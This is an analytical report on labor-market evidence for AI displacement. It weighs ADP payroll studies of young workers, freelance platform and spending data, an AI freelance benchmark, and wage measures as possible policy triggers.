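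The exposed occupations held about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the 11% fall cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 points of that, leaving the total 1.9% lower. Young workers hold only 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's sample, so the loss in exposed occupations equals about 0.5% of all its jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11). Assuming that only two-fifths of young workers had exposed jobs would give 0.3%. Over the same period, employment across all ages in the sample rose 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 4%.

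By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by about 4 points in the next 11 months. It had grown slightly faster over the 32 months it took to reach 15%, but the figures are rounded to whole points, so the difference in pace may be noise. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different method that compares jobs within the same firm, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a single series.

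### Fewer hires, mostly where AI replaces tasks

Hiring and departure rates in ADP's records have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of AI exposure. Departures fell by a similar amount or more in the most exposed occupations, whereas they should have risen relative to other occupations if companies were dismissing young workers because of AI. Hiring of young workers fell more in the most exposed occupations than in the others. Companies have mostly kept the young programmers and customer service staff they had, and have replaced fewer of those who left.

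A hiring freeze can shrink the youngest group of workers even if the freeze has nothing to do with AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, illustrates this with a hypothetical occupation that has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody joins or is laid off for one year, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size.

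Exposed occupations may be especially prone to this, because many of them require a degree and their workers start later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond by looking at two groups for whom hiring works more similarly in exposed and less exposed jobs: 18- to 21-year-olds, and workers in jobs that don't require a degree. In both groups, employment in exposed jobs diverges from employment in less exposed ones, though the figures for 18- to 21-year-olds are volatile.

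The type of AI use also matters. The researchers scored each occupation on how much of its recorded Claude use replaces a person's effort and how much assists it. Where replacement was one standard deviation higher (roughly the distance from an average occupation to one in the top sixth), employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower among workers over 40. Assistance had no clear relationship with young people's employment but was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

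This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general hiring freeze would be concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But the distinction between replacing and assisting workers is rough, and the states with the heaviest Claude use may differ from the others in many ways.

### Interest rates and timing

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. In March 2022, just as job ads for the occupations most exposed to AI were peaking, the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They argue that companies in these sectors cut back quickly when borrowing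 gets expensive or the outlook worsens. Ads for exposed occupations also fell more than other ads in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

They add that employment fell too soon for AI to explain it. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT into their own software until that March, and did not launch a version with data protection for businesses until that August. Large firms would have had to redesign their work around a consumer chatbot within about six months, while its answers were often unreliable.

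Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied with data on how strongly each occupation's employment has responded to past changes in interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. In the study's August revision, allowing for this sensitivity changed the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8.

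This test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity data come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, as the researchers acknowledge. The data may therefore be a poor guide to how software companies reacted in 2022, and they don't separate young workers from older ones.

The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and come down, which is a stronger argument against blaming rates. But hiring in general has stayed weak. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes this to a market in which companies neither hire nor fire much, and young people depend on new openings more than anyone else. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates of young adults have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education. That could explain why young people as a whole are struggling, but not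 why those in exposed occupations have done so much worse than others their age, unless hiring also slowed more in those occupations.

The critics were partly right about timing. In the February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. Suppose a software company cuts its young staff by 20% in every occupation. That widens the simple gap, because most of the company's staff are in exposed occupations, but it doesn't affect the comparison inside the firm. With this stricter method, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The researchers concluded that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses.

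In August, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that the stricter estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. The case for an AI effect is therefore weak for 2022 and 2023 and stronger from 2024. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the decline on the researchers' dashboard sped up at the same time, with employment of young workers in exposed jobs falling 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that.

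### Older trends, education and remote work

In a version of the sample that starts in 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office work continued and restaurants closed. This relative level has since fallen about 30 points, which erased the pandemic gain and left it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

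The boom had already unwound by November 2022. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years. It also persists when the researchers leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so over-hiring by the technology industry can't fully explain it. The boom does show how a policy trigger could give a false alarm, because a rule that measured the drop from a recent peak, as the minimum rule does with vacancies, would have recorded a 13-point fall before ChatGPT's release.

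The strongest objection to the estimate is that it may partly reflect differences in education. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and in the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth shrinks by about half, from 17.9 points to 9.1. In the sample that starts in 2021, it shrinks from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is not statistically significant.

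The smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is the better estimate if university students learned less during the pandemic or employers became warier of hiring them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that universities provide, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed ones and rose in the least exposed, which a decline in university education can't explain.

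Remote work is harder to rule out, because many exposed jobs can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used data from online professional profiles and job ads and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. New York Fed economists quoted by Axios think that remote work "has meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' problems, and that generative AI may matter more in the future.

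### A smaller gap in national surveys

ADP's data overrepresent large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table gives the difference in the youngest workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey | Survey's margin of error |
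|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points | +10.4 to +38.6 |

ADP's payroll data and the government survey agree closely for the office industries where AI should matter most. Nationally, however, the gap in the survey is about a sixth of the gap in ADP's data and could be zero. A policy trigger set at 10 points would have gone off by 2024 using ADP's figures, but would not have gone off using the government's.

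Part of the difference comes from the survey. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weight it gives to different groups. Counting respondents without those weights roughly doubles the survey gap, to 4.7 points. Young people may also have moved from ADP's large clients to small firms outside the sample, in which case ADP's records would show a loss even though these workers had only changed employers.

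*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly household survey to examine the summer of 2026, when AI use at work might have become common enough to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly that summer either.

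Graduates who find work can still earn less than they otherwise would have. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that, among new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Graduates who enter those sectors may also be missing from the exposed group in ADP's records.

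### Hiring in other records

Government records that link workers to employers cover far more firms than ADP does. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses them to compare combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York, by exposure to AI. In the most exposed combinations, hires of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. The paper estimates that early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell 12% over the next ten quarters, mostly because of the drop in hiring.

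Tucker estimates that interest rates explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment, which supports only part of the critics' case. However, an immediate fall is hard to attribute to AI because, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue, few companies could have reorganized so quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that some of the trends may also have started before ChatGPT. Tucker's method is also less precise than ADP's because it groups workers by industry, so a bank's security guards are counted with its analysts.

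*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, using the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment changed little. The drop was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI.

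Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that themselves reduce junior hiring. For example, a company might recruit an AI specialist because it already planned to employ fewer beginners. Liu and Webber found that adopters posted slightly more job ads overall, which is compatible with fewer junior jobs because a firm can increase senior hiring while cutting junior hiring.

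Denmark offers a stricter test because Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could study detailed national records of workers and workplaces. Young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations declined there as well. But according to the Stanford lab's summary of their 2026 paper, the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This suggests that something else, such as remote work or weak demand, causes at least part of the decline in Denmark and elsewhere.

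The Danish result is limited evidence against displacement. One company can encourage its staff to use chatbots without replacing anyone, while another automates its customer service without giving staff any AI tools. A company that never adopts AI may also cut hiring because it is losing customers to a competitor that uses it.

French evidence resembles the American evidence. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount, so a French trigger based on total employment would not have been activated.

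In Canada, hiring fell without such a clear connection to AI. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, published by Head Topics in November 2026, reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of a substantial AI effect, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link*, a Canadian study of the youth labor market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than layoffs. A trigger based only on youth hiring would probably have gone off in Canada, and a government that took it as a measure of AI displacement would probably have been wrong.

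### The monthly dashboard as a trigger

In June 2026, the Stanford lab and ADP's research arm turned the ADP study into a public dashboard, which they update monthly. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, the sample at launch had 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in over 730 occupations in November 2022. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, announced the June 2026 results before a webinar on July 22, about three weeks after the month ended. The official figures on hires take longer to come out.

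*Canaries Dashboard* (Richardson) shows that in July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Employment of all ages in highly exposed jobs was 0.1% higher, after a 0.2% fall in June. The figure for all ages is probably too close to zero to be a useful trigger, since it would keep switching on and off. The figure for young workers has been negative since October 2023. A rule that required six straight months of decline would have been triggered by the March 2024 data, around the time the stricter comparison within firms began to show a significant effect.

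But nobody could have consulted the dashboard in March 2024, and its figures for that month may have changed since. Each month the sample moves forward to cover the latest five years and includes only firms that were ADP clients for the whole period. When a firm closes or switches to another payroll company, it drops out of all the earlier months too. The window that ended in April 2026 began in May 2021. Unless the lab changes its method, in late 2027 the window will no longer include November 2022, the starting point for its comparisons. A law that relied on that starting point would have to fix it in advance.

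The five-year survival requirement also excludes new firms. If small new companies that run largely on AI took business from older ones, the dashboard would miss both the jobs they created and the jobs lost when older firms closed.

The larger problem is that the data depend on one company. ADP's records are confidential, so outside researchers can download results by occupation but can't recalculate them from individual records. ADP can review the study to prevent the release of confidential information, and it helps fund the Stanford lab. None of this suggests that ADP has influenced the findings, but a government that spent billions based on a statistic would want its auditors to be able to check it. ADP could also stop sharing the data, or its client list could change after a merger. On the other hand, a private series would have continued through the 2025 government shutdown.

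Some of the bias can be corrected. ADP Research says that its clients tend to grow faster than other businesses, and it adjusts its national employment report with official payroll counts. The dashboard doesn't yet make a similar adjustment, though the lab plans to use a larger, reweighted sample. A government could require ADP and its competitors to supply the same figures under contract, and check them against state records every quarter. Collecting occupations in those state records would be better still, but every employer would have to report more.

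Legislators are already looking at the data. A California state senator's website carries slides by one of the study's researchers. The slides, *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), describe the findings as "Correlations, not causal". That limitation matters most for a policy that targets only AI, such as a tax on automation.

| Test | ADP dashboard | Government hiring records |
|---|---|---|
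| Moves early | Good: the youngest group shrinks while total employment still grows | Good: hires fall before employment |
| Prompt and stable figures | Mixed: about three weeks late, but the sample and its history change | Poor: Tucker's 2026 study followed employment only to mid-2025 |
| Separates AI from other causes | Poor before 2024, fair since | Poor: industries, not occupations |
| Catches reduced hiring | Good, though mainly at larger firms | Good |
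| Hard to distort | Fair: pay is hard to fake, but job titles are not | Good: employers must report the people they pay |

ADP assigns occupations from job titles, which is the weak point in its data. If a company renamed its junior programmers "AI operations associates," ADP could classify them in another occupation, and the exposure gap would change even though their work had not. Employers would have little reason to do this if the trigger only paid benefits to people out of work, but they would have a reason if it taxed companies that cut exposed jobs.

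## Do freelance markets give an earlier signal?

Payroll records leave out the translators, copywriters and illustrators whom companies pay by the project. These freelancers are probably the first people to lose work when AI can do it. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, explains why in *AI's first substitution*. A company can let a freelancer's contract expire and not post another, without paying severance. It also usually buys a well-defined task, such as a blog post or a logo, which is the kind of work AI does well. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that an employee's job is harder to replace because it also includes meetings, emails and supervising others.

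Most of the evidence comes from online marketplaces. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a project, freelancers bid for it, and the client hires one or more of them.

### Jobs, pay and earnings

A freelancer's earnings equal the number of jobs times the hours per job times the hourly rate. AI can reduce any one of these without changing the others. Suppose a translator does ten jobs a month, each taking five hours at $30 an hour, and earns $1,500. Then clients start sending her AI drafts to correct, which takes half the time. She still gets ten jobs at $30 an hour, but she earns $750. Data on job posts and hourly rates would not show this loss.

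*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI and expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that clients who use the same tools base the price on the shorter working time. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, but they are a reason to track what clients pay as well as how many jobs they post.

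Average freelance earnings can fall even when demand does not. If twice as many people compete for the same work, the average freelancer earns half as much, although clients spend the same amount. Total client spending avoids this problem, so it is probably the best single measure of demand.

### The first platform studies

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less, before and after its release. Jobs and earnings had followed similar trends in both groups until then. Afterward, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. The results were almost identical for designers and artists after the release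 of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022. A general slowdown is an unlikely explanation, because the writing and image freelancers started to lose work at different times, each after the release of a tool that did their kind of work.

The 2% figure probably understates the loss. Most freelancers start no job in most months, and the study's method of converting its estimates into percentages is unreliable when most of the values are zero. The same paper reports that writers' chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that those who found work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, that is about 14% fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). The data also include only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they leave out anyone who had already closed an account.

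*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) used 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023 to compare writing and coding jobs, which are easy to automate, with jobs that need manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the automatable jobs had fallen 21% relative to the manual ones. Writing posts fell most, by 30%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Image-creation posts fell 17% after image generators came out.

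The journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports that competition among freelancers increased as posts became scarcer. Another 2025 study, by Teutloff and colleagues, found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short-term jobs, according to a summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). That fits the idea that clients first cut the contracts that are easiest to end.

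Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with higher past earnings tended to lose more work, possibly because AI helped weaker writers produce similar quality at a lower price. They found no evidence that a good record protected freelancers. A trigger based only on beginners' freelance work would therefore miss part of the loss. In payroll data, by contrast, the youngest workers have had the largest losses.

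### What companies have spent since

A freelance marketplace has data only on what companies spend there. Ramp processes companies' card payments and bank transfers, so its records show when a company spends less on freelancers and more on AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses these records from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, and includes only companies that paid a freelance marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022.

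These companies cut the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of the companies were spending nothing on the marketplaces.

Some of that drop would have happened without AI. A company that hired freelancers in early 2022 may have finished its project, and the sample excludes companies that started hiring freelancers later, whose arrival would have offset such departures. The companies' total spending on marketplaces also began to shrink later than the early studies suggest. It grew until 2024, though more slowly than their other spending.

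To isolate the effect of AI, Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had relied on them little. The heaviest users cut marketplace spending more and raised AI spending more. For each $1 they cut from marketplaces, they spent an extra $0.03 on AI, while the next-heaviest users spent an extra $0.30. These amounts exclude the staff time needed to run the AI. The heaviest users' marketplace spending had been unusually high in late 2021, so part of their later drop may be a return to normal.

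Across the whole sample, AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 points, more than five times the 0.52-point fall in the marketplaces' share. Most of the AI budget must be going to something other than replacing freelancers, so the $0.03 does not mean that companies buy AI mainly for that purpose.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of Upwork job posts, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). It found that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as all posts between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Both companies would benefit if readers concluded that AI creates work for freelancers, so neither had a reason to exaggerate this decline, which makes the finding more credible. Content writing's share of all posts then fell from about 1.8% to 1.3% in the following year.

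ChatGPT use only partly predicts which kinds of freelance work lose share. Chin and colleagues tested whether work that people used ChatGPT for heavily lost share on Upwork while other work gained it. This held for 43 of 63 kinds of work, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Web development lost 2 points of share in the year to early 2026, while mobile development gained 2.3. A trigger that counted only web development would have recorded a loss that may partly reflect clients asking for a different kind of software.

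### Why average pay misleads

Clients are most likely to use AI for cheap, simple jobs. When these disappear, the average price of the remaining jobs goes up even if nobody gets a raise. With invented numbers for a small marketplace:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs | 100 at $50 | 40 at $50 |
| Complex jobs | 20 at $500 | 20 at $450 |
| Total spending | $15,000 | $11,000 |
| Average pay per job | $125 | $183 |

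Average pay rises by 47% even though no job pays more than before, some pay less, and total spending falls by 27%. One remedy is to hold the mix of jobs fixed and calculate what the original 120 jobs would cost at the new prices, which is $14,000, or 7% less than before. This requires prices for each type of job, which platforms rarely publish.

Upwork's own results show the same pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, the value of work on the platform fell 3.6% from a year earlier and the number of active clients fell 4%, but spending per client rose 5% to a record, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said the roughly 10% of volume that the company had classed as more exposed to automation was shrinking faster than it had expected.

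Upwork's volume was $914 million in the third quarter, down from $966 million in the second. Upwork (2026) told investors that spending per contract rose 9% over the year to a record high. Even if volume had stayed the same over the year, that would mean about 8% fewer contracts. The rise may reflect a shift toward "higher-value, more complex work", as Upwork says, but the figures would look much the same if the simple work had disappeared.

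Pay per project can also rise because projects get bigger. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for similar posts without AI. On hourly contracts, rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours. So the larger budgets probably pay for more work rather than higher rates.

A platform can also lose business for reasons that have little to do with AI replacing freelancers. Upwork says people now ask AI assistants for recommendations instead of using search engines, which changes how customers find it. Fiverr's chief executive describes a similar shift in PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026). A client who never reaches Fiverr may hire the same illustrator elsewhere, and that job would appear as lost work in Fiverr's figures. Both companies are also pursuing larger projects. Fiverr cut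 its financial forecast in July 2026 while making this change, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026).

### Testing AI on real freelance projects

A government could try to get a signal before the freelance market shows one by testing what AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

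A client who could use AI for a project still has to decide whether to try it. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and running the AI and checking its work costs $50. If the AI fails, the client pays the freelancer as well. The expected cost of trying AI first is:

$50 + (1 − success rate) × $200

At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first and hiring the freelancer if it fails costs $245 on average, so the client goes straight to the freelancer, who charges $200. At 21%, the average cost is $208, still slightly more than the freelancer's price. At 41.3%, it is $167, and the client should try AI first. The break-even point is 25%, so a steady improvement in AI can cause a sudden loss of freelance work once the success rate passes that point. If checking is harder and the AI attempt and checking together cost $110, the break-even point rises to 55%, and the freelancer keeps the job even with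 the newest model.

A high score on the index shows that AI can do the work, but not who will do it. Clients may keep a freelancer because they trust her or don't want to write detailed instructions, and she may use the same AI to finish sooner and take on more projects.

AI can also take work long before it scores well on the index. Job posts for writing had fallen 30% by mid-2023, more than two years before the best agent scored 2.5%. Clients who wanted a cheap product description evidently didn't need professional quality, or used AI for a first draft and finished it themselves. The index is therefore a poor early warning for simple tasks. It may be a better one for large projects, which Upwork and Fiverr are now counting on.

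### Do payroll jobs follow?

A fall in freelance work would be most useful as a signal if payroll jobs in the same occupations fell later. Freelance work may have fallen anywhere from zero to about a year earlier. Freelance posts for writing and coding had dropped by mid-2023. In ADP's payroll records, young workers' job losses were already well under way by then on the simple measure, but became significant only in 2024 on the stricter one.

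The clearest freelance losses are in writing, whereas the payroll evidence is mostly about programmers and customer service workers. None of the studies here tracks the same occupation in both markets, so it is unknown whether freelance losses predict payroll losses.

Freelance markets may not give an earlier signal. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that online and ordinary hiring are poor substitutes for each other. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that freelance platforms cover a small part of the labor market and mostly leave out work done in teams, so findings from them are hard to generalize. Freelance spending could even rise as payroll jobs disappeared, if companies cut staff and gave some of their work to freelancers.

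Ramp's data are also evidence against a simple sequence in which job losses follow freelance losses. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked AI spending at 21,559 American companies to employment histories from online professional profiles. Companies that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the next two years than similar companies that had not yet adopted it, and 12% more entry-level staff. Companies that spent less saw no significant change.

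Fast-growing companies are more likely to buy AI, and comparing early adopters with later ones only partly corrects for that. Companies that use Ramp are also not typical American employers. Still, the study makes it plausible for a company to drop its freelancers and hire more employees in the same year. Ramp could test this directly by checking whether companies that cut freelance spending later cut or added staff.

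### A signal about people whom benefits miss

Most freelancers fall outside ordinary unemployment insurance. If a fall in freelance work triggered extra weeks of regular benefits, the money would go to laid-off employees, not to the freelancers who lost work. A program like the 2020 one for gig workers would reach them, if states could start paying it faster than they did then. Many freelancers on these platforms are also abroad. When an American company stops hiring a writer in Bangladesh, the platform's figures fall but no American has lost work.

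| Test | Freelance posts and spending | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Moves early | Good for writing and images; lead over payroll jobs unknown | Poor for simple tasks, which clients gave to AI years earlier; untested for large projects |
| Prompt and stable figures | Poor: platforms report quarterly and choose what to publish | Poor: new scores appear when someone tests a new model |
| Separates AI from other causes | Fair in 2022–2023, when losses followed specific AI releases; weaker since search traffic changed | Good for what AI can do, but it does not measure lost work |
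| Catches reduced hiring | Poor: contract work only | Poor: it does not measure hiring |
| Hard to distort | Poor: company strategy changes the mix, and platforms have investors to reassure | Fair: human evaluators judge the work, but developers could train for the test |

Some of these problems come from how platforms publish data, and a law could fix them by requiring large marketplaces to report each month how many contracts clients signed and how much they paid, by type and size of job and by the freelancer's country. Statisticians could then hold the mix of jobs fixed and leave out work done abroad. Clients could still move to another platform or hire freelancers directly, so they would need tax or payment records to confirm that the work had disappeared.

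## Would occupational wages show displacement before employment does?

Wages can be an early sign of AI displacement only if employers change them readily. A freelancer's pay can fall with the next contract, but employees usually keep the same salary until they or their employer revisit it.

Suppose an insurance company pays its claims handlers $50,000 a year, and new software can do a handler's work for $45,000. If pay adjusts freely, the company offers its handlers $45,000, and they accept because other insurers now offer the same. Pay falls 10% and nobody loses a job, so the change would show up only in wage data. If pay is sticky, the company keeps paying $50,000 and stops replacing handlers who leave. Employment falls first, and real pay falls later, mostly through inflation. At 3.5% annual inflation, a frozen salary loses about 10% of its purchasing power in three years.

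Research on layoffs favors the view that wages are sticky. In *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, Davis and Krolikowski (2025) surveyed people on unemployment benefits. Most would have taken a pay cut of 5% to 10% to save their job, but employers almost never discussed one with them. A third of people on permanent layoff would have accepted a 25% cut, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Pay cuts versus layoffs*.

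AI could also raise pay in an occupation that is losing jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who treat a job as a bundle of tasks. If AI takes over the simple tasks, such as typing up claims, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and it pays better. If AI takes over the expert tasks, such as spotting fraud, more people can do what is left, and pay falls. A trigger based on falling wages would miss the first kind of displacement.

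### Why average pay can rise as jobs disappear

Pay has risen faster than the national average in some industries that have lost jobs. Dallas Fed economist Scott Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that employment in computer systems design had fallen 5% since late 2022, while average weekly pay there rose 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. In the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, employment fell 1% and pay rose 8.5%.

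Part of that rise may come from a change in who is left. Take a team of five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000. Two juniors leave, and the company doesn't replace them:

Before: (5 × $50,000 + 5 × $100,000) / 10 = $75,000

After: (3 × $50,000 + 5 × $100,000) / 8 = $81,250

Average pay has risen 8% although nobody got a raise. If the company also cut everyone's salary by 5%, the average would be about $77,200, still 3% higher than before. A change in the mix of workers can also lower average pay. Hazell and Taska (2022), in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, give the example of an economy that hires bankers and baristas. If the share of baristas rises, the average pay of new hires falls, even though both jobs pay the same as before.

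One fix is to follow the same workers. The eight people who stayed on the team have had no raise, so their pay growth is zero. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Wage Growth Tracker does this by comparing what people earn in two interviews 12 months apart. But the method leaves out the two juniors who left, and people's pay usually rises as they gain experience, so it tends to overstate how fast pay for a given job is rising.

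The other fix is to hold the groups constant, as with freelance prices. Statisticians calculate pay growth separately for juniors and seniors, then combine the two using the original five-to-five split. This also gives zero growth here. The method needs enough people in every group, which is hard to get when a group is as narrow as 22- to 25-year-old paralegals.

### What payroll records show about pay

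Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied both fixes to ADP's payroll records, which contain each worker's annual base salary. They found no clear gap in young workers' pay to match the 19% gap in their employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs, at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Older new hires in exposed jobs did slightly better than other older new hires.

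So far, employers have adjusted through employment rather than pay. The researchers suggest that either pay is sticky in the short run or the opposite effects that Autor and Thompson describe are canceling out. The data could also miss some pay cuts because they cover only base salary, which excludes bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and company shares. This excluded pay is largest in the highly paid office jobs most exposed to AI, and a company that wanted to pay less without cutting salaries would probably reduce it first.

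Davis's results favor the canceling explanation. Across 205 occupations, he found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth since late 2022. He then let the effect vary with each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The premium is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters.

In occupations with no experience premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium of 40%, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, and near the top of the range, pay growth was about 0.2 points higher. Davis argues that AI can replace textbook knowledge but not experience, so it competes with all workers in occupations with no premium and helps senior staff in those with a high one.

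These effects are small, since 0.28 points on a $50,000 salary is $140. They are also hard to use as a policy trigger, because the same technology pushes pay down in one exposed occupation and up in another. Not every analysis agrees with Davis's. *The AI wage premium hit 62%* (Smith, 2026) describes an analysis of 321 occupations by the investment firm Apollo that found weaker pay growth in exposed jobs.

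### Pay in job advertisements

Advertised pay should move before the pay of existing staff, since a company can offer less for its next vacancy without cutting anyone's salary. Indeed publishes a tracker of advertised pay that compares the same groups of jobs over time. Adrjan and Lydon (2024), in *What do wages in online job postings tell us about wage growth?*, explain the method. For each combination of job title, region and type of pay (hourly, monthly or annual), the tracker compares the median advertised pay with that of a year earlier. It reports the median of these changes within days of the end of the month.

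A switch from junior to senior ads doesn't distort the tracker as long as the job titles differ. But if a company keeps the title "analyst" and starts asking for five years' experience, the tracker records the higher pay as a raise. Coverage is a bigger weakness, because only 25% of American ads in the 2018 to 2022 data stated pay. Of those, 72% gave an hourly rate, so the salaried office jobs most exposed to AI are thinly covered.

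According to Indeed Hiring Lab, Indeed's wage tracker led the Atlanta Fed's measure and the official Employment Cost Index by about six months when pay growth sped up after the pandemic. All three peaked at roughly the same time, however, so the tracker gave little warning of the slowdown. Nobody has tested whether it leads when pay in a single occupation falls.

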